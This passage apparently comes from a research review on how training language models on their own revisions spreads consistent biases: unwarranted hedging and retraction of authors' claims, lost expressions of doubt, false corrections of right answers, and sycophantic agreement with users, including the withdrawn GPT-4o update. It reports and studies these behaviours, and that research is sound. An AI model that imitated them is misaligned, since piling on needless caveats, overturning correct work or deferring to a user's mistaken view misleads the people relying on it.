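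Zhang and Pavlick had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write new examples, then used up to 73,080 of them to train classifiers built on the same model. They repeated this from six starting points, which differed in how much human-written data the classifier had already been trained on. Only one starting point clearly showed the predicted pattern of accuracy rising on ordinary examples and falling on the test for reliance on shortcuts. In most settings, however, adding human-written data helped more or hurt less on that test than adding model-written data.

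They then built a deliberately biased set from the same model's examples, in which every "yes" example fitted the shortcut and no other example did. Accuracy dropped towards zero on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Their counts help explain the difference. With equal numbers of each label, about 90% of the human-written examples with complete word overlap had the answer "yes", compared with about 91% of the model-written ones. The shortcut was therefore hardly more reliable in the new data than in the old, and it applied to few examples. The largest ordinary set would have contained roughly 940 examples that supported the shortcut and 90 that contradicted it, whereas the biased set of the same size had 24,360 that supported it and none that contradicted it.

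Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, even saw a bias shrink. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to general questions, then had it choose between pairs of news summaries. Its preference for summaries by the original Llama model over those by others fell from 0.258 to 0.193, where 0 means no preference. Training on answers from several models lowered it to 0.159, and training on human answers eliminated it. But the training data contained no judgements of summaries, so it gave the model no examples of the bias. Training on its own answers also made the model's writing slightly more predictable.

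These results can be reconciled if a consistent fault grows only when it is stronger in the data than in the student. Zhang and Pavlick's ordinary examples contained the shortcut at about its usual strength, so they would do little to increase the student's reliance on it, while the biased set would do much more. In subliminal learning, the instruction to love owls creates the difference between the data and the student. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, found that inherited bias caused harm on tasks directly related to it. That also fits the explanation, although the explanation doesn't predict the size of the harm.

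The explanation accounts for whether training makes a fault more or less common, but not for why the fault's rate in the student would overshoot its rate in the data. Testing both would require measuring the same fault in the student before training, in the revisions, and in the student after training, with sampling at temperature 1. None of these studies did this for a reviser's faults. Until one does, the most suspect revisions are those whose instructions push the reviser to do more of what it already tends to do, such as instructions that ask for more caution from a model that already hedges.

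## Added hedging and lost expressions of doubt

Counting hedges doesn't show whether they belong in the answer. A hedge is *warranted* if the available material supports it and *unwarranted* otherwise. Suppose a research team tests a method on two datasets and writes that it works on any dataset. A reviser that changes this to "works on both datasets we tested" corrects an overstatement. If the team had already limited its claim to the two datasets, adding a sentence about what the results don't prove would also make the draft more cautious, but it would tell the reader nothing new and leave the answer with more hedges than it warrants.

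### Nine ways to ask for a revision

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models add unsupported qualifications when they revise scientific papers. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers first posted online before ChatGPT's release. Eight versions of GPT and four models from other developers rewrote each paragraph. The models received only the paragraph, a note on its position in the paper, and a request to revise it to hold up under peer review.

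Another model then compared every sentence of the rewrites with the original paragraph and gave it one of seven labels. Three labels counted as ungrounded qualifications: statements about what the results do not show, doubts that the original did not raise, and vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings". Limitations already stated in the original did not count. To test the labeling model, Liao and colleagues planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The model flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

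The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, or about one in twenty paragraphs. The rate was 0.02 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-5.5 and 0.94 for GPT-6-astra, the newest version in the study. At the original paragraphs' average length of 128 words, GPT-6-astra's rate is more than one per paragraph. The newer GPT versions also ran with more reasoning, which may explain part of the rise. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both had a rate of 0.05, close to the authors' own.

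Liao and colleagues also tracked how the rewrites treated each of the original authors' claims. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of them and retracted 7.9%, meaning the rewrite denied that the claim held or that the authors had shown it. No other model retracted more than 1%. In one paper, the authors took their results to imply that their method was a general model, but GPT-6-astra wrote that the findings did not establish general applicability.

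These changes depended heavily on the request. When asked only to polish, all twelve models had rates between 0.02 and 0.06. A later test used nine requests and fewer models, with these results for GPT-6-astra.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a conference submission | 11% | 0% |
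| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

The request to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications in response to it. A request to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect, although the stakes are the same. The last two requests don't mention reviewers, so a model can start hedging without anticipating criticism. The final request could have led to bolder claims as well as weaker ones, but GPT-6-astra softened nearly a third of the claims.

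GPT-6-astra also hedged when it had no author's paragraph to revise. Liao and colleagues gave the models a sheet listing a paper's method and all its results, including the unfavourable ones, and asked them to write the paragraphs themselves. The prompt did not mention review. Every discussion paragraph GPT-6-astra wrote contained at least one ungrounded qualification.

In the part of the study closest to self-revision, a model reviewed the paragraph, listed its main weaknesses and rewrote it in response, for three rounds. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, although two of them had retracted almost none in single rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2% after one round and 4.6% after three. When the models only polished the paragraph three times, hedging stayed at the authors' level.

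GPT-6-astra retracted 25% of claims in the first round and 17% in the third, but it had not returned to the authors' position. The share of claims missing from its text rose from 8% to 30%, and a missing claim can't count as retracted. Its paragraphs also grew to more than twice their original length, with about five ungrounded qualifications in each.

Some of this increase follows from the design, because the model had to address its own review and the coder treated any doubt raised there as ungrounded. But a model in a self-revision pipeline also has to address its own review, and several principles in *Constitutional AI* were likewise instructions to list faults.

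### Good retractions and redundant qualifications

The coder could judge only whether the original paragraph supported a qualification. Two PhD students therefore read the full papers to judge whether the caution was right. They examined 58 claims from passages that GPT-6-astra had rewritten in response to a reviewer's likely concerns. The model had apparently retracted most of these claims. The students agreed that the rewrites had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary.

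The outright retractions were better justified. The two students agreed that 18 changes were retractions, that 13 of these were warranted, and that one was unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both considered well supported. For example, one paper had explained a result by saying that simpler datasets are easier to interpret. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparisons did not separate text length from other differences between the datasets, and the full paper confirmed this. In a less successful change, GPT-6-astra questioned whether one journal's summaries were simpler than another's, although readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed that they were.

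The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 written by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was true but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

The rate of ungrounded qualifications overstates the amount of unwarranted hedging, because the full papers justified at least a quarter of the sampled qualifications. A developer who discarded every revision that weakened a claim would also lose good corrections. GPT-6-astra made those corrections after reading a single paragraph, which suggests that overstatement is often visible in the wording. A student model could perhaps learn to recognise it too, but the same training data would also teach it to add redundant hedges.

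### Hedges that score well

Developers often have a model score revisions and keep the best, so it matters whether models give hedged text higher scores. Liao and colleagues had two models review each paragraph and score it from 1 to 10. Rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored higher than polished versions for all four models tested, by 1.2 points for GPT-6-astra. Another model then deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the rewrites, and their overall scores fell by 0.8 points on average. Scores fell further when more words were deleted, so part of the drop may reflect lost content.

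Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, half polished and half rewritten for a reviewer. They found the rewritten paragraphs harder to read, although AI reviewers had given them higher marks for clarity. They also rated the writer's apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the rewritten paragraphs, compared with 4.4 in the polished ones. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but the result is a reason not to select revisions by a model's score alone.

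Liao and colleagues showed that a reviser can add hedges consistently enough to shift its rewrites in the same direction. They did not train a student model on these rewrites, so their results don't show whether a student would learn to hedge at the same rate or amplify the habit.

### Correct answers with the doubt removed

A reviser can also remove doubt that the student needs. This happens in self-distillation, where a model with extra information produces answers or probabilities, and a copy without that information trains on them. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers on 100 difficult mathematics problems. Without a solution in its prompt, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used words from a list of ten that express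 doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", about 183 times. With a correct solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used those words about nine times.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written unaided in one version and after seeing a solution in the other. The table gives accuracy on two years of the AIME competition and two easier sets of problems.

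| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with a solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the unaided answers had little effect on accuracy, but training on the guided answers cut accuracy on the 2024 competition by more than half. All the answers in both sets were correct.

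The guided model's confidence was warranted because it had the solution, but the student model will have only the problem, so the same confidence would be unwarranted. How much confidence is warranted therefore depends on what the student has when it is used, which may be less than the reviser had. A reviser that works from a reference answer or expert feedback may leave out expressions of doubt and checks that the student will need.

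### Doubt, length and skipped steps

The missing doubt may not have caused the drop in accuracy, because the training experiment also changed the length of the answers. The unaided training answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the student may have learned to stop too soon. Guided answers may also skip steps that the model could get from the solution. The guided answers did contain less doubt even for their length, since words of doubt fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5 on the 100 problems.

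Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of doubt in a separate experiment. They trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times. Each token receives a score, *A*, which is positive if the attempt did better than the others and negative if it did worse. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely. Wherever the model had written one of the ten words of doubt, the researchers replaced the score with

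$$\tilde{A} = \min(A,\,-0.5)$$

Training therefore discouraged those words even in correct answers. The model's accuracy fell, though less than it did under self-distillation. This is causal evidence, because only the penalty differed from normal training. But the answers also became shorter, which may explain part of the drop. The list also included "check" and "alternatively", and penalising those words may discourage the model from checking its work or trying another method. Penalising equally common neutral words would help show how much of the harm came from penalising expressions of doubt in particular.

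A companion paper by several of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), targeted expressions of doubt more directly. The researchers instructed five models to proceed without expressing doubt, collected 800 correct answers from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. The models never saw a solution, so they could not have copied steps from one. All five then solved between 2 and 11 fewer of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.

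The size of these drops is uncertain. Each model's score before training was the better of its results with greedy decoding and with sampling. The largest model (32 billion parameters) solved 80% of the problems with sampling and 50% with greedy decoding before training, and 43% after. If the researchers used greedy decoding for the trained model, as they did in a related experiment, the drop under the same decoding method would be 7 points instead of 37. An instruction to proceed directly probably also shortened the answers.

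The companion paper's other experiments involved no training. When Kim and colleagues blocked two models from using nine words that express doubt, performance dropped by around 10%, although the models sometimes substituted phrases such as "hold on". In another test, they cut off failed solutions partway through, inserted a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. Around 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. When the cut was near the end, models almost never reached the right answer without the inserted doubt. The inserted words were too few for their length alone to explain this effect, although they may have led the model to write a longer continuation.

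In the companion paper's sample of doubts that no visible error had prompted, only about 24% came when the reasoning had gone wrong, so an editor who deleted every doubt about a correct step would remove about three in four. However, the model can't predict which doubts will be useful, and one that appears partway through a solution can change everything that follows. A needless disclaimer at the end of a finished answer comes too late to change it.

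### When shorter answers work

Confident, short answers do not always perform worse. Kim and colleagues also trained a student to match a copy's probabilities, as in the second phase of He and colleagues' method, but their copy had a solution *c* in its prompt. For the student's answer *y* to problem *x*, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

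where *D* measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities for the next token. Differences were largest at words of doubt, up to 6.8 times the average for one form of "Hmm", so training put unusual pressure on those words.

On chemistry questions, this method made answers shorter and more accurate. The chemistry set contained only six main types of question, and the test questions came from the same types. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its accuracy on the 2024 AIME. When the researchers trained another model on at most 128 mathematics problems, it quickly learned to solve them with answers up to eight times shorter, but got worse at new competition problems. Expressions of doubt apparently matter less on familiar types of problem than on unfamiliar ones.

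One problem was to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across added up to 999 and the three numbers read down added up to 99. The student trained by self-distillation correctly worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8, but it left out the second condition when it counted the possibilities, and answered 1,000 instead of 45. It checked its reasoning only against the example in the question. A model trained with ordinary GRPO applied both conditions, tried further examples and got the right answer.

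The method from He and colleagues shortened answers and still improved accuracy in mathematics, but their copy of the model received only a verdict on the student's answer, not a worked solution. This may explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues found that the model expressed less doubt as the information in its prompt became more complete.

They also found that the loss of doubt can grow during training. In most of their experiments the copy stayed fixed, but when they slowly updated it to follow the student, the answers became even shorter and accuracy fell further. They suggest a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the copy more confident, which then makes the student more confident still. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model and uses the result as the next reviser could create a similar loop. Prompting for as much uncertainty as possible did not solve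 the problem. It raised the number of doubt words in guided answers from about 9 to 31, still far below 183, and training on these answers still caused a large drop.

### Other changes in one direction

Revision can also change style in a consistent direction. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories written by people and measured 13 features of style. When the prompt asked the models to improve the stories, all 13 features moved in the same direction in all three models. On average, the rewrites had 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 67% more commas. A neutral request to rewrite had almost the same effect. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, but 85% of the comparisons still showed a change in the original direction.

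Some of these changes depended on the draft. Contractions fell sharply in transcribed speech but barely changed in recollections that were already formal. A student model could learn this pattern, because a text's informality is evident from the text itself. Van Nuenen also repeated the rewriting three times for 50 stories and found that most features were similar each time. But that comparison used the finished texts, which also vary with the original stories, so it doesn't show how much of the change would recur.

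Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays and found a similar loss of personal voice. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models reduced pronouns by between 31% and 56% and increased adjectives by between 40% and 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

The models' effect on opinions depended on the task. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who let a model write much of the text were neutral about 69% more often than essays by people who wrote without a model. The heavy users had chosen how much to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. In the revised essays about self-driving cars, the models tended to shift the argument in favour of the technology.

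### Why correctness checks miss these errors

Checking final answers can't detect added hedging or lost expressions of doubt. The guided mathematics answers were all correct, and most of the qualifications added to the scientific paragraphs were true. Filtering for correct answers could even select for confident revisions if the reviser is most often right when it has seen the solution. To find these errors, a developer has to measure hedging and doubt directly and compare them with the amount warranted by the information the student will have.

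The direction of the error can also change with the prompt. GPT-6-astra added almost no hedges when it polished a paragraph and many when it checked one, and the mathematics model dropped most of its expressions of doubt when it could see a solution. A developer can therefore learn something about the source of a bias by changing the prompt, but mixing instructions at random won't necessarily cancel it. Liao and colleagues tried nine requests on GPT-6-astra. Six increased hedging and the three polishing requests left it near the authors' level, so a dataset that mixed all nine would still contain too many hedges.

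## False corrections and agreement with the user

Some revisions make a right answer wrong, unlike those that only add a redundant hedge. In a *false correction*, the reviser replaces a right answer without the user having suggested another. For example, an instruction to find faults might lead it to name Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital. In *sycophancy*, the reviser moves the answer towards a view that the user has stated or hinted at, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". The two revisions may be identical, but in the sycophantic case the prompt contains a cue that predicts the error, and the student can learn to follow that cue.

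### Four outcomes of a revision

If every answer is either right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes. The counts for Gemma 3 4B from *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* can be arranged in a table of these outcomes. The questions were puzzles in which the model had to work out from people's statements which of them were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie.

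| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 47 | 12 | 59 |
| Wrong before revision | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *R* the share of wrong drafts that the reviser repairs, and *S* the share of right drafts that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a + (1-a)R - aS$$

Gemma repaired 66% of its wrong drafts (*R*) and spoiled 20% of its right ones (*S*). The repairs added 27 points to its accuracy and the spoiled answers removed 12, for a net gain of 15. Revision helps only while the accuracy of the drafts, *a*, is below *R*/(*R* + *S*), which is about 76% here. If a model with the same rates started at 90%, revision would repair about 7 answers in 100, spoil about 18 and lower accuracy to about 78%. The rates will differ between models and tasks, but the formula shows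 why revision can lower accuracy when most drafts are already right.

The net gain of 15 doesn't show whether the 12 spoiled answers have anything in common, because the table sorts answers only by whether they are right. The reviser may have turned knights into knaves about as often as knaves into knights, in puzzles of every kind. Or it may have treated every accusation as true, and so always turned a knight into a knave. Both revisers would produce the same table, but only the second would give the student a habit to learn. Some of the 27 repairs could even come from that habit, in puzzles where the accused person really was a knave.

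The table also does not show whether the same answers would go wrong in a second run. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) makes the related point that a majority vote over several corrected answers can reject a harmful change that occurs in only one of them. If the change recurred in most of them, the vote would keep it.

A student trained on the revisions would learn from 26 wrong answers (the total in the second column) instead of the 41 in the drafts. The 12 answers that revision made wrong may still do more damage than the 14 that stayed wrong, because the base model had solved those 12 puzzles at the first attempt. If the student starts from the same model, training on those 12 revisions pushes it away from correct answers it could already give.

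### Requests that presuppose a fault

The wording of a request affects how many correct answers the reviser changes to wrong ones. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) compared three sets of instructions on models that are now old. The first asked the model to find problems with its answer and then use them to improve it. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third asked whether the response was the most appropriate one, without using the words "correct" or "incorrect".

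| Model | Before revision | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

These accuracies are averages over several sets of questions. In one example, the model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it objected that snakes also live in other places and changed its answer to "tropical forest". With the neutral wording, it kept "field".

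Liu and colleagues explain the losses by assuming that a biased instruction makes the model change some extra answers at random. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions with five options, and the instruction makes it switch to a random other option on 10% of them. It loses 7.5 points from right answers and gains only about 0.6 from wrong ones. Random changes can therefore explain a fall in accuracy, but so can changes that always favour, say, the broader option. Even if the model picks its new answers at random, its decision to overturn the old ones is not random, so these errors can be described as either random or systematic.

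Newer models show the same tendency in code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, five models judged correct and faulty programs for more than 700 tasks, under three instructions. The models had to answer only yes or no under the first, and also explain their answer under the second. Under the third, they had to give a verdict and then, if it was no, the reasons and a corrected program. The more detailed instructions made the models reject correct programs more often. Misleading written reasoning can't have caused the rejections under the third instruction, because the verdict came first. But the models had already been instructed to follow a "no" with reasons and a corrected program.

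When models look for problems in their own answers, false criticism can make the answers worse. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had five models answer, critique and revise their answers to 1,025 text-only questions from *MatSciBench*, a test of college-level materials science. Across all five models, revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, possibly because more of the answers to easy questions were right before revision.

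In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model changed the answer because it had found a fault that wasn't there. That describes almost any false correction, so it doesn't show whether the invented faults resemble one another. The smaller categories are more specific. Changes to rounding or precision account for 8.7% of the cases, and invented constraints for 5.4%. A student model trained on the rounding cases could learn to round excessively, even if the numbers in them had nothing else in common.

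### A model that reviews its own work

A reviser has to reject a draft before it can repair or spoil it, and separating the two steps shows where the harm arises. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes the repair rate *R* as the chance that the model flags a wrong answer times the chance that it then corrects it. The spoiling rate *S* is the chance that the model flags a right answer times the chance that it then makes it wrong. In that work, the model repaired 80% to 97% of the wrong claims it had flagged because it received a reference value for each flagged claim, which a model doing pure self-revision does not have.

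*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate all four chances. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, and different models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once after receiving the reviewer's criticism.

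| Reviewer | Wrong drafts rejected | Of these, repaired | Right drafts rejected | Of these, spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini found more of its errors than the other reviewers did, but it also rejected 35% of its right answers. It changed only three of these and repeated its original answer after the other 15 criticisms. All three changed answers became wrong, as Tanveer notes, which was inevitable because each problem has only one right number. The gain of six points under self-review could be due to chance. The reviews by gpt-oss-20b may look more careful than they were, because 16% were unreadable and counted as approvals.

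Whether the 15 ignored criticisms affect training depends on what the examples contain. If an example contains only the prompt and the final answer, as in *Constitutional AI*, the student trains on the three spoiled answers but on none of the mistaken criticisms. If the example also contains the draft and the critique, as in the method of Bell and colleagues, the student trains on all 18 mistaken criticisms. It can then learn to call correct answers wrong, even from examples whose final answer is correct.

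Another 23 of Gemini's revisions replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong one. These are included in the four-way table among the answers that stayed wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when a model flags a wrong answer, it usually replaces it with another wrong one. This happened more than half the time in every group with enough cases to measure. Such changes might make the errors in a dataset more scattered if the drafts repeated one common mistake, or more alike if the revisions converge on the same wrong answer.

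A model can therefore tell right drafts from wrong ones to some extent and still gain nothing by revising. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on the MalAlgoQA question set, yet their accuracy hardly changed. For example, a hypothetical model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, then revises 30% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. If it picks at random among the three remaining options, it corrects about two wrong answers and replaces two or three right ones with wrong ones. On film reviews, where the right rating is more a matter of opinion, the five models revised wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

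### Where self-correction works

In some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on several kinds of task, without outside feedback. One was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed assignment clause by clause. The tests also included BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as shares of all questions.

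| Task | Stayed right | Spoiled | Repaired | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 22.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 61.3% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 21.75% | 13.25% | 12.75% | 52.25% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 2.5% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 78.0% |

On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On HLE, Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 wrong answers, so its accuracy on the 200 questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. With accuracy that low, many of the right first answers may have been lucky guesses, and the revisions second guesses. If so, the changes from right to wrong are mostly sampling error, and the student would have little to learn from their content.

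Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily answers to each of the 23 BBEH tasks can be verified. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from revision (rank correlation 0.65). Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on puzzles about liars and by 12.7 on calculations with time, but fell by 4.3 on film recommendations and by 3.4 on a task about sarcasm. The SAT prompt, unlike those for the other tasks, asked for a check of each clause, which may partly explain the low rate of spoiled SAT answers. Neutral wording alone doesn't prevent false corrections. For example, the BBEH critique prompt told the model to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and Haiku still spoiled more than a third of its right multiple-choice answers.

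Frequent revision can lower or raise a model's score. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues, Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues when it could reconsider them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. All these experiments used only prompting, so they show what a reviser would put into a dataset but not what a model trained on that dataset would learn.

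### Errors that models miss in their own answers

The same models that invent faults on request often overlook real ones when nobody asks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as the claim that one plus one is three. In the other, the error stood at the end of the model's own answer, and the model could continue writing from there. Tsui measured the gap between the two as

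$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is the relative drop of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models didn't lack the knowledge to correct their own errors, since they could correct the same errors in users' messages.

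Planted errors may exaggerate the effect. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge or ability to correct most of these errors in either position.

The blind spot seems to come largely from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. The median number per answer was zero in five ordinary fine-tuning sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of answers by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training. Tsui measured both reductions only on answers that contain an error, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to overturn a right answer. Kumar and colleagues found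 that training only on successful corrections made their model change more right answers to wrong ones.

The blind spot may be smaller in a self-revision pipeline, because the request for a critique usually comes in a new message and the model is not simply continuing its answer. Errors it still misses stay in the data. The student usually starts from the same model, so these are the errors it is most likely to make already, and training on them would preserve old mistakes more than it would add new ones.

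### Training on flawed judgements of right and wrong

The research on Gemma also tested training a model on its own revisions. The model judged its solution to a puzzle and revised it if it found the solution wrong, for up to four rounds. Whenever the model rejected one version and accepted the next, the two became a training pair, and the model learned to prefer the later version. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this preference training uses examples that each contain a worse answer as well as a better one.

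In a test with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model judged poorly, rejecting 24 of the right ones and accepting 21 of the wrong ones. Some training pairs must therefore have taught it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Even so, training raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 42.2%. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, and a 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8%. With a simpler method that used the true answers to judge solutions and involved no revision, the 4-, 12- and 1-billion-parameter models reached 46.6%, 53.6% and 12.5%.

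This is direct evidence that a model can improve by training on its own revisions even when some of them are false corrections. The improvement is consistent with random errors partly cancelling, but also with a systematic error that did less harm than the repairs did good. Comparing the model with those that had the true answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because the gap in performance combines the effects of false corrections, missed errors and the different training methods.

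### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy became a widely studied problem after Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in 2023. They asked AI assistants factual questions, then said the answers didn't seem right and asked if the assistants were sure. The assistants often apologised and abandoned correct answers. The researchers also found that people comparing two answers tended to favour the one that matched the user's views, so training on such comparisons can reward agreement.

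In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The case is only an analogy for self-revision, because the model was trained with rewards for answers that users liked, not by imitating revisions. Still, it shows how a small, steady preference for agreement can change a model's general behaviour.

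Sycophancy in self-revision can leave accuracy unchanged and still teach the model to agree with users. For example, users might state an opinion in each of 100 prompts and be right in half of them, while the reviser changes an answer only to match the user's opinion.

| User's opinion | Prompts | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Wrong | 50 | 0 | 12 | −12 |
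| Total | 100 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The factual errors may have no consistent direction, since one user believes a date that is too early and another a date that is too late. But all 24 changes move the answer towards the user's belief, and the student learns to agree with the user as much from the repaired answers as from the spoiled ones. A check for correctness would remove the 12 spoiled answers and keep the 12 repaired ones. It would also keep correct answers that contradict a mistaken user, so what the student learns would depend on the balance between these and the repairs.

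It also matters where the user's opinion appears. If it is in the original prompt, it will be in the training example, and the student can learn to agree with it. If the user objects only after seeing the draft, as in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a pipeline that stores only the original prompt and the final answer leaves the objection out. Training on the wrong answer may then make the student less accurate or more confident in falsehoods, but the example doesn't show an answer changing under pressure.

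A request to find problems in an answer suggests that the person asking thinks it is wrong, even if nobody has proposed an alternative. A model that has learned to agree with people may respond with a false correction. This sycophancy could explain part of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured, but their experiment can't distinguish it from a genuine search for problems that produces a mistaken objection.

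Models don't defer to every false statement. In Tsui's experiment, the models were much better at correcting errors in the user's message than errors in their own answers. But many of the user's errors were obvious and the user didn't defend them, whereas in the 2023 tests the user openly doubted the model's answer.

In the closest fine-tuning experiment, Burns and colleagues put a weak model's label in each prompt as a stated opinion, and the strong student learned to repeat it. The stated opinion always matched the training label, whereas a reviser that gives in to the user only sometimes would teach agreement less strongly. The experiment used a weak model's labels rather than revisions, but it shows that a student readily learns to agree when the prompt contains the view to agree with.

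### Wrong answers with a shared manner

False corrections may have nothing in common except a confident tone. Fine-tuning on answers that people or models have made wrong on purpose can indicate what a student would learn from them. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 answers each, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. The subjects were finance, health, law and programming. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in programming, where all were obvious. A language model then rated the trained models' answers to new questions. The table gives the number it rated dangerous, out of about 100.

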